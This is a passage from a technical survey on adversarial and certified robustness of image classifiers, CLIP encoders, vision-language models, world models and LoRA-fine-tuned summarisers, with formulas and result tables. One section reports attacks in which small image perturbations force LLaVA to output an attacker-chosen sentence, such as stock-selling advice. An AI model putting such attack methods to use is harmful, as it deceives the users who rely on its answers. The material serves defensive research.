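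On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter model trained for a radius of 36/255 had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. Another of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Size alone brought limited gains at the smaller radius, where an earlier model with 86 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, had 40.7% certified accuracy. At a radius of 1, the best earlier model in the comparison had 14.2%.

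LipNeXt would suit the composition rule well because a developer could freeze everything before the final classifier, set L to 1 and train a new head. But Hu and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same dataset, and they leave training on image-text pairs to future work. The constant would hold on a new task, but the radii also depend on the leads between classes, and nobody knows how large those would be.

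Other recent designs leave the same gap. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports two convolutional configurations for CIFAR-10, one with over 90% clean accuracy and the other with 74% clean and 64.3% certified accuracy. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) certifies a transformer-style network that uses shifts instead of attention on common image classification datasets. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

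Researchers have come closer to testing large certified encoders on new tasks by averaging an existing encoder's features over noisy copies of each image. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three families of encoders pretrained on captioned images. It leaves the encoders' weights unchanged and adds small trained modules before and after each encoder to reduce the effect of the noise.

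Their guarantee concerns the cosine similarity between the clean features and the averaged features of an attacked image. If noise of standard deviation σ leaves the features with an average similarity of s to the clean ones, the similarity under any ℓ2 change up to ε is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − ε/σ ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For s = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, this gives about 0.75, so an attack can turn the features by at most about 42 degrees. Xia and colleagues extend the guarantee to predictions in image classification and image-text retrieval. A prediction is safe if the clean features are more than 42 degrees from every boundary between classes, which is a demanding requirement when classes are similar.

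*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same kind of averaging to give an encoder a Lipschitz constant, then certifies classifiers built on top of it. For features of length 1, the constant is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. In the worked case above, that would give a radius of 0.25. This bound depends on the noise and feature length, not on the encoder's weights, so it would still hold if a developer fine-tuned the encoder.

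## Randomized smoothing after fine-tuning

Randomized smoothing can certify a whole classifier, not just its encoder, and the proof holds for any weights. A developer can therefore certify a model after any kind of fine-tuning, although the certified radius may be too small to be useful.

### From votes to a radius

Smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a voting classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* sets out the standard procedure for an image x:

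1. Make a few copies of x, usually 100, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run f on the copies and note the most common answer, class A.
2. Make many more noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many of them f assigns to class A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to class A. With the usual settings, the bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
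4. If p is above 0.5, return class A with the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. No change to x with a Euclidean length below R can alter the voting classifier's answer. The formula is the two-class form of the theorem, which treats all the other votes as if they went to a single class. If the developer also knows that no other class has a probability above q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large as R.

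To see why this works, suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the image. The noisy copies now spread around x + δ instead of x. Of all the classifiers that assign class A to a share p of the original copies, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share for class A after the attack is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the worst case, the top class's share of the votes stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). No network can lose more votes than this, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or weights.

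For example, let σ be 0.25. If p is 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If p falls to 0.80, the radius is 0.25 × 0.84, or about 0.21. Class A still wins the vote easily, but the radius has shrunk by nearly two-thirds.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, p is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. Certifying larger radii usually requires more noise, which hides more of the image. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, with the best noise level for each radius.

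### What fine-tuning can change

After fine-tuning, the developer can rerun the procedure on the new weights and get a valid certificate. Unlike a Lipschitz bound, the new radius depends only on which classes the model predicts for noisy copies of the input, not on how much each layer has changed.

However, fine-tuning can reduce the model's accuracy on noisy images, which also reduces the radius. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR image has a Euclidean length of about 14, more than 20 times the radius of 0.58. Images with this much noise look very different from ordinary ones, and fine-tuning on clean images does not include them. If the model's share of correct votes falls from 99% to 80%, the radius shrinks as in the example. If the share falls below half, the voting classifier can no longer certify the correct answer.

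### Pretraining on mixed noise

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, tested how much of this accuracy survives clean fine-tuning. They pretrained three 152-layer ResNets on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size. The first was trained on clean images, the second on images with noise of σ = 0.25, and the third on a mixture of clean images and images with various noise levels. They fine-tuned each backbone on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

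| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | All weights | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% / 10.1% | 94.3% / 10.1% |
| Clean | σ = 0.25 | 77.6% / 69.4% | 23.8% / 16.5% |
| σ = 0.25 | Clean | 94.4% / 21.6% | 84.8% / 65.9% |
| σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.25 | 83.1% / 72.6% | 77.9% / 72.6% |
| Mixed | Clean, one epoch | 96.6% / 65.9% | 94.7% / 65.3% |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0% / 71.4% | 96.0% / 67.3% |

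The clean backbone's 10.1% is about what a classifier would score by giving every noisy image the same label. In another test, this figure was the same at every radius up to 1, which suggests that the model did that. Its certificates were valid, but most were for wrong answers, which is possible because smoothing proves only that an answer is stable.

The backbone pretrained at a single noise level behaved like the adversarially trained backbones in earlier experiments. It kept most of its robustness when frozen but lost most of it when all the weights were fine-tuned on clean data.

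The model pretrained with mixed noise was an exception to this pattern. After clean fine-tuning of all the weights, its certified accuracy was only 1.2 points below the best in the table, and its clean accuracy was the highest. Its certified accuracy was also higher after full-length clean fine-tuning than after a single epoch.

However, the 98.0% clean accuracy and the 71.4% certified accuracy belong to two different classifiers. The first comes from running the network once without noise, which provides no certificate. The certified voting classifier was right on 85.5% of unaltered images, so a developer who needs certified answers still gives up more than 12 points of clean accuracy.

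Qiu and colleagues attribute the results to the difference between the pretraining and fine-tuning images. A backbone pretrained only on noisy images has to change a lot to handle clean ones and loses its robustness, while one pretrained on both needs only small adjustments. This explanation fits the table, but they did not measure how much the weights or features changed. Mixed-noise pretraining might also lead the network to produce similar features for clean and noisy versions of an image, so that what it learns from clean images carries over to noisy ones.

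The method also worked on four smaller datasets. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned standard ImageNet weights on clean or noisy images.

| Dataset | Standard weights, clean fine-tuning | Standard weights, σ = 0.25 fine-tuning | Mixed-noise weights, clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 91.3% / 3.5% | 50.8% / 60.3% | 91.8% / 84.2% |
| Food | 78.0% / 4.0% | 56.0% / 61.7% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
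| Flowers | 92.2% / 10.1% | 31.9% / 68.7% | 87.5% / 74.4% |
| Textures | 68.6% / 20.8% | 31.2% / 44.8% | 66.5% / 54.7% |

In the middle column, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy because a network fine-tuned only on noisy images can do badly on images without noise. Varying the noise level during fine-tuning can avoid this problem. On CIFAR-10, using mixed noise in both stages gave 97.9% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy. Qiu and colleagues list a higher certified accuracy of 80.1% in a comparison with other methods, but do not explain what they did differently to reach it.

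#### Batch normalisation

The figures above for mixed-noise pretraining depend on Qiu and colleagues' replacement of the ResNet's usual batch normalisation with layer normalisation. With batch normalisation, clean fine-tuning gave 98.3% clean accuracy but only 12.3% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was 71.4% with either layer or group normalisation, and 66.3% with instance normalisation.

These three alternatives compute their means and variances from one image at a time, so they normalise a clean image the same way in pretraining and fine-tuning. Batch normalisation computes them from a mix of clean and noisy images during pretraining but only clean ones during fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues argue that this shift forces the network to change and forget its robustness.

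Batch normalisation may be a more direct cause of the loss in certified accuracy. After clean fine-tuning, the running averages in these layers describe clean images, but the voting classifier applies them to noisy ones. Recomputing the averages on noisy images, without changing any weights, would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch. If it restored most of the certified accuracy, developers could keep their existing ResNets.

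In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, robustness transfer needed both mixed noise in pretraining and a suitable normalisation layer. These results do not support their claim that replacing batch normalisation is enough, without the feature freezing that Shafahi and colleagues recommended. The backbone pretrained at a single noise level also had layer normalisation, but its certified accuracy still fell to 21.6%.

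#### Adding noise during fine-tuning

Developers with an ordinary backbone can train on noisy images from the new task. Fu and Wang (2024) did this with parameter-efficient methods in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*. For a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights, their LoRA version trained only 81,000. One round of fine-tuning could teach the model both the new task and how to handle noise, with results comparable to two separate rounds.

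Fu and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 61% with LoRA on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, but this figure is hard to compare with others because they list results by noise level instead of radius. They also list a clean accuracy of only 3.9% for this model. If that refers to the network without noise, adapting it to noisy images made it nearly useless on ordinary ones.

### Copying a robust teacher

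A developer who already has a certifiably robust model can use it to train another one. Vaishnavi and colleagues, whose later study attributes the benefits of pretraining to higher clean accuracy, proposed a method for this called certified robustness transfer. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022), a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a robust teacher on noisy images. If z_T and z_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student, and η is the noise, the loss for an image x is

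‖z_T(x + η) − z_S(x + η)‖₂

If the teacher gives the correct class an average probability of 0.95 over the noisy copies, and the student's probability is never more than 0.05 lower, the student's average is at least 0.90. The student therefore tends to vote correctly on those copies too. This loss compares the two models on noisy images, with the same kind of noise as in the vote, whereas the distillation penalty of Shafahi and colleagues uses unaltered images.

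The teacher in the main tests was a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with SmoothMix, a slower method for certified robustness. Its average certified radius at σ = 0.25 was 0.550. Three students with newer architectures reached 0.554 to 0.564, compared with 0.516 to 0.551 when Vaishnavi and colleagues trained those architectures directly with SmoothMix. The students trained in 3.4 to 4.8 hours instead of 15 to 45, about eight times faster on average. They could also serve as teachers, and the average radius was still 0.559 after three transfers in a row.

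The eightfold saving in training time excludes the 19 hours needed to train the teacher. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a smaller teacher first and counted the training time for both models, the saving for a ResNet-110 was about twofold.

A teacher's robustness can also limit its student's. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the best small teacher and its larger student both had an average radius of 0.684. Training the larger network directly gave 0.820.

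All of these transfers were between architectures, with the same dataset and classes. The method alone cannot adapt a model to a new task, because the teacher outputs no probabilities for the new classes. It could help a developer who has already trained a robust model for the new task and wants to change the architecture.

### Removing the noise first

A developer can place a denoiser in front of the classifier instead of training the classifier to handle noise. *Denoised Smoothing (2020)* introduced this approach. Each noisy copy passes through a network trained to remove noise and then through an ordinary classifier, whose prediction counts as one vote. The theorem holds for any function f, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together.

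Denoised smoothing suits fine-tuning well because training the classifier leaves the denoiser unchanged. The developer can fine-tune the classifier on clean images, put the denoiser in front of it and certify the combination. The classifier needs to be accurate only on denoised images, which look much more like its training data than noisy ones do.

The early denoisers were not good enough to compete with classifiers trained on noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results with public diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models shrink an image slightly as they add noise, multiplying it by √α and adding noise of variance 1 − α. To match the noise used in smoothing, Carlini and colleagues choose the step at which

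(1 − α)/α = σ²

They then scale the noisy copy by √α and use the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Running all the remaining steps would produce a sharper picture but take much longer and make the classifier less accurate. They suspect that the extra steps destroy information about the original image.

Their CIFAR-10 test used a public vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. With the diffusion denoiser, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 76.7%, higher than the 71.4% that Qiu and colleagues reached with mixed-noise pretraining and clean fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because the transformer had far more pretraining data and the denoiser added 50 million weights.

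The denoiser also has to suit the new task. For instance, a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs may remove important details from medical scans, so a developer with unusual images might have to train a new denoiser.

#### Fine-tuning for denoised images

Denoising is never perfect. If ε is the noise that was added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the classifier receives

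x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The error that remains after denoising grows with the noise level σ, partly because heavier noise is harder to estimate. Carlini and colleagues found that fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 79.3% at a radius of 0.25.

Two later methods choose the training images more carefully. One, from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), deals with denoised images that no longer show the original object. Training a classifier to give such an image its old label could teach it something false, so the method drops denoised copies that the classifier does not recognise as the original class, keeping the most recognisable one if it recognises none. Updating about 1% of the classifier's weights this way raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a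 radius of 2 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the noise in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised image, much as PGD adjusts an image, and then train on the result. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
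|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, fine-tuned on random denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the hardest ones | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

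The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 test images, so 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images and a larger classifier. The difference between 74% and 71.1% is therefore too small to show that one system is better.

At a radius of 2, Jang and colleagues, who discarded the unrecognisable images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues, who sought out difficult ones, both reached about 40%. Fine-tuning on random denoised images reached 39%. The classifiers and test images differed, but these results suggest that much of the benefit at this radius comes from fine-tuning on denoised images, however they are chosen. Choosing the hardest ones made more difference at other radii.

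On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 54.6% at a radius of 0.75 and 46.6% at a radius of 1, compared with 48.7% and 35.5% for the fine-tuned transformer of Carlini and colleagues. The transformer had higher certified accuracy at radii of 0.25 and 0.5.

Other recent work changes the denoising process and leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (2025)*, using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy in tests with heavy noise on 250 ImageNet images.

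Even without fine-tuning, Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, far above LipNeXt's 22.4%. But a LipNeXt certificate has no chance of sampling error and takes one run of the network, whereas a smoothing certificate takes thousands.

### The cost of certifying again

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using a 2018 graphics card. At those speeds, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours, and certifying a sample of 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours. The developer has to repeat the certification after each round of fine-tuning.

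Each vote takes more compute with a diffusion model. On an A100, a much faster card, the CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images per second, so 100,000 copies would take about two minutes. For ImageNet, they used only 10,000 copies and reported 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. As written, that is about four hours per certificate, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds is for a whole batch.

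Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, the ResNet-50 took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and classified 65% of images correctly, abstaining on 12%. A developer could certify a test set to estimate how robust the fine-tuned model is, then use 100 copies for routine predictions, though those predictions would not be individually certified.

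If the new model votes much like the old one, the developer can reuse the old votes. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, estimate an upper limit ζ on how often the two models disagree on noisy copies of an image. The new model must then choose class A with a probability of at least p − ζ, so its radius is at least

σ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

In the example with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, a disagreement of 1% reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.58 to 0.51, and a disagreement of 19% reduces it to 0.21. Estimating the disagreement saves time because the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point takes about 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%.

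Ugare and colleagues tested the method on networks whose weights they had rounded or pruned. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed fewer than 1% of votes on average, and reusing the old votes made certification up to 4.1 times faster. After they removed 20% of the weights from an ImageNet model, the method was sometimes slower than certifying the model from scratch.

They did not test fine-tuned models, whose predictions may differ from the original model's much more often. The method might still help when a developer briefly retrains a model on the same task. If the new task has different classes, the old and new votes cannot be compared, and the developer has to certify the model from scratch.

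## Vision-language models and language models after further training

Vision-language models often use the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, connect CLIP's frozen image encoder to a language model that describes images or answers questions about them. Anyone who can disturb the image features can therefore influence the text. Developers can make the encoder robust, but the language model usually needs its own training, which may affect how much the robust encoder helps.

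### Two ways to make CLIP robust

CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ produce vectors in the same space. This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the new task. The developer writes a sentence tₖ for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class with the highest score:

fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

The sentence vectors act as the rows of a linear head. As with other ordinary encoders, small attacks reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero.

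TeCoA, introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), applies the min-max recipe of Mądry and colleagues to this classifier. It trains the image encoder on attacked, labelled images and keeps the text encoder fixed:

min over φ of Σᵢ max over ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log [ exp f_y(z) / Σₖ exp fₖ(z) ]

Here z is the attacked version of image xᵢ, and y is the image's correct class. TeCoA improved on CLIP's robustness by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

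Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. TeCoA arranges images only in relation to the class names in its training set, usually those of ImageNet, which can distort the features of everything else. The cosine also ignores the length of a feature vector, so training can change the lengths freely, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors at full length. Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text:

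min over φ of Σᵢ max over ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖₂²

φ₀ is the original encoder. Unlike feature distillation on clean images, FARE compares the new features of the attacked image with the old features of the clean one. Suppose the largest distance between them is d for some image. The clean image is itself a permitted input, so its new features are also within d of the old ones. By the triangle inequality, no attack within the budget can then move the new features by more than 2d. A low FARE loss therefore means both that the encoder has changed little and that it is hard to disturb. Training only estimates d with PGD, so this is not a certificate.

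Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that moving a feature vector of length ℓ by a distance d changes its cosine similarity with any sentence's embedding by at most 2d/ℓ. If ℓ is 10 and d is 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, so a class that leads by more than 0.2 stays ahead.

### Replacing the encoder without retraining

FARE keeps the features close to CLIP's so that developers can put the new encoder into an existing system without changing the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, using encoders trained for two epochs on ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives clean results, then results under attack at 4/255. CIDEr scores captions by comparing them with human captions, and the scores can exceed 100.

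| Image encoder | Zero-shot accuracy, 13 datasets | LLaVA captions (COCO) | LLaVA question answering (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% / 0.0% | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 54.2% / 31.9% | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 31.7% |
| FARE | 61.1% / 32.4% | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% |

The two robust encoders withstood attacks about equally well in classification and question answering, but FARE reduced clean performance less. Its fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. LLaVA still lost 13 points on clean captions, and an attack removed more than half of the remaining score.

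Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks. With the original encoder they succeeded every time, even at 2/255. With either robust encoder, all 150 attempts at 4/255 failed. The protection weakens beyond the training budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, repeated the test at 16/255, and the attack succeeded in 65% of cases with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. They suspect that TeCoA's figure is lower partly because the model uses the image less, since its captions were also the least accurate.

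As with DINOv2, attacks designed for one system also worked on another that shared its encoder. Images designed to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 when both used the original CLIP, although their language models differ. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images.

### Fine-tuning CLIP as it was pretrained

ImageNet covers only a small part of what CLIP learned from the web. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore resumes CLIP's original training task with attacked images. The method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image-caption pairs from the web. In each batch, the attack alters all the images together to make them hard to match with their captions, and the encoder then learns to match them correctly. The full version adds two penalties, one on changes in the features and one on changes in the matching probabilities.

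The comparison below uses a small version of CLIP and averages results over 14 datasets. All the fine-tuning and attacks used a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR (TeCoA with guided attention) | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
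| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

TGA-ZSR would rank second under PGD, but AutoAttack removed practically all its robustness.

FARE did much worse relative to TeCoA here than in the tests at 4/255. It also trailed TeCoA when Schlarmann and colleagues trained both at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, so FARE may need larger perturbations during training. None of the methods trained at 1/255 is very robust to stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, AdvFLYP's accuracy was 4.15% and TeCoA's was 2.49%.

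Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet with generated captions to separate the effect of the data from that of the training task. This gave more robustness than earlier methods but less than training on the web data, so the data and the task both seem to matter. The web data did not help everywhere. On satellite photographs, AdvFLYP without penalties scored 4.67% under AutoAttack, compared with 13.11% for TeCoA. On four variants of ImageNet, the full version of AdvFLYP scored only one percentage point higher than the best ImageNet-trained method under PGD.

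Wang and colleagues pretrained a CLIP-style model on attacked web images from the start. Under attacks of size 4/255, its accuracy on ImageNet was 60.0%, against 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. On a dataset of car models, it scored 88.0% and FARE scored 12.7%. Wang and colleagues believe that short fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to that dataset. Their model was also larger and was trained on billions of samples, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference. Like AdvFLYP, their model did badly on satellite images, scoring 5.0% against FARE's 11.1%. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a newer fine-tuning method with TeCoA, FARE and AdvFLYP.

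### Training the language model on a robust encoder

Developers who build a vision-language model from an image encoder and a language model have to train the connection between them. LLaVA's standard training has two stages, and the encoder stays frozen in both. The first stage trains a small projection that turns image features into inputs for the language model. The second trains the projection and the language model, here with LoRA, to follow instructions about images.

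Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran this training on clean images with several encoders. The training resembles linear probing, except that the "head" is a seven-billion-parameter language model. The table gives average scores on clean images, then under two attacks at 8/255. The stronger attack uses several reference answers and attacks the most resistant images again.

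| Frozen encoder | Captions (2 datasets) | Question answering (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 5.1 / 1.1 | 54.6% / 12.5% / 0% |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | 54.3 / 20.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 19.1% / 10.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 / 39.0 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 25.9% / 14.2% |
| CLIP-style model pretrained on attacked web images | 96.1 / 64.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 32.5% / 25.9% |

Training the language model on clean images preserved much of the encoder's robustness, as linear probing does for classifiers. Scores depended heavily on the choice of encoder. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower scores to its features having to stay close to CLIP's. The encoder in the last row was also trained on far more attacked images, which could explain much of the gap.

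A test that takes little compute can help with choosing an encoder before the compute-intensive training starts. Malik and colleagues trained a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then measured zero-shot accuracy under attack. Encoders trained on attacked image-text pairs did well in this test and later in LLaVA. Encoders trained only to classify ImageNet did badly in the test, and the one they then put into LLaVA did badly there too.

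They also tried adversarial training in the second stage, with three-step PGD at 4/255. When they started from the best robust encoder in the table, this raised the scores under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions. It lowered the scores on clean inputs by 4.0 points for captions and 2.5 for questions. Adversarial training failed when they started from standard CLIP, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

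The gain disappeared when Malik and colleagues also updated the encoder during adversarial training. The caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 they had achieved without adversarially training the language model.

Wang and colleagues updated the encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate and still saw improvements. Under attack at 8/255, adversarial tuning raised LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 41.1% to 52.4% and its COCO caption score from 76.4 to 81.3, but its caption score on clean images fell from 120.1 to 108.6. The low learning rate may have protected the encoder, but the two studies also used different encoders and training budgets. Wang and colleagues compared the result with a model that had no adversarial tuning, so freezing the encoder might have worked even better.

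Both studies kept the encoder frozen during clean training, so they do not show what happens when a developer trains a robust encoder on clean images as part of a vision-language model. In classifiers, training on clean images destroyed most of the robustness, and attaching a language model does not remove the cause. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the clean training, with the newly trained encoder as the target. This would fit the robust features to the finished system, but they tested only systems with frozen encoders.

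### Robust encoders for world models

A world model predicts how an environment will change when a robot acts. Many consist of an encoder, which turns a camera image into features, and a predictor, which computes the next features from the current ones and an action. Robots can use these predictions to plan, so a small change to an image could lead to a bad plan.

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, prove that a good predictor cannot make up for a fragile encoder. If attacked images of two different situations receive the same features, the predictor must predict the same outcome for both when given the same action. If the true outcomes differ, at least one prediction is wrong. In their experiments, adversarially training the predictor on a frozen ordinary encoder added little or no robustness and reduced performance on clean images.

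They then applied FARE to the encoders of four world models and kept the predictors frozen. In one test, the r2Dreamer model compared a plan suited to the robot's real situation with a plan suited to a different one. An attack at 16/255 made it rank the wrong plan higher in 90%, 63% and 77% of cases on three simulated tasks. After FARE training at 8/255, these rates fell to 15%, 13% and 7%. The frozen predictor still worked with the new encoder because FARE had kept the features close to the old ones.

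The improvement was smaller for Cosmos 3, a much larger model tested on recordings of real robots. After FARE, the standardised error in the robot's estimated position fell from 1.34 to 0.94 under attack and rose from 0.73 to 0.78 without an attack.

Rathbun and colleagues found that FARE needed images from the robot's own task, whereas earlier work had used ImageNet. For two of the models, 4,096 task images were enough. The researchers suggest that these images help the encoder keep the information the task requires while ignoring the attacker's changes. Broad web data worked for CLIP, but CLIP has to handle many kinds of image, while each of these world models handles only a few. FARE controls the features only on its training images and others like them. Nern and colleagues similarly found that robust classifiers became more sensitive on unfamiliar images.

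The choice of features to stabilise also matters. In r2Dreamer, the predictor uses an internal state computed from the encoder's output. That state could still change when only the output was stabilised, so Rathbun and colleagues added it to the FARE loss. The speech models of Mousavi and colleagues had a similar problem when only their last layer was robust.

### How robustness differs for text

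TeCoA and FARE protect only the image input. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the approach to CLIP's text encoder with a loss similar to TeCoA's, but the definitions used for images do not fit text very well.

An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255, but can't make an equally small change to a word. Replacing one letter may produce a harmless typo or a different word, and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore limit the number or type of edits, or require the new text to keep its meaning. Some training methods avoid the problem by perturbing the vectors that represent words inside the model. A model that is robust to those perturbations may still fail on reworded text, because a paraphrase can move the vectors much further.

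Open-ended answers such as summaries are also difficult because no norm-bounded certificate covers them. A classifier's certificate depends on a fixed list of classes, which a summary lacks. Two summaries can use different words and mean the same thing, or differ in a single number and contradict each other. Certifying the image encoder of a vision-language model does not remove this limit, because a bound on how far the features move does not establish which sentences the language model will write.

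Most robustness tests of language models measure either whether the output stays stable when someone rewords the input or whether the model refuses harmful requests. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Stable answers after LoRA fine-tuning

In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the stability of language models fine-tuned with LoRA to summarise articles. They altered the articles by adding typos and deleting words, substituting synonyms, or paraphrasing the full text, then compared the resulting summaries with those of the original articles.

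Their method, S²R², adds two terms to the usual training loss. One splits each summary into segments and penalises changes in meaning, with extra weight on the segment that changes most. The other penalises large LoRA corrections. If an altered article changes a layer's input by E, and the layer has frozen weights M₀ and a correction BAᵀ, its output changes by

E M₀ + E BAᵀ

A small correction keeps the second part small, so that part cannot amplify the change by much. But it can also cancel less of the first part, so a smaller correction is not necessarily more stable.

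The table compares S²R² with two earlier robust fine-tuning methods, R3F and SMART, with results averaged over the three kinds of alteration. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary. The change in meaning is one minus a similarity score between the model's two summaries. The last column grows with the size of the LoRA corrections. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model and articles | Method | Relative change in ROUGE-L | Change in meaning | Size of corrections |
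|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news | R3F | 8.1% | 0.62 | 234 |
| BART, news | SMART | 0.6% | 0.18 | 203 |
| BART, news | S²R² | 0.3% | 0.20 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B, biomedical | R3F | 13.0% | 0.52 | 565 |
| Mistral-7B, biomedical | SMART | 12.4% | 0.49 | 462 |
| Mistral-7B, biomedical | S²R² | 7.5% | 0.55 | 58 |

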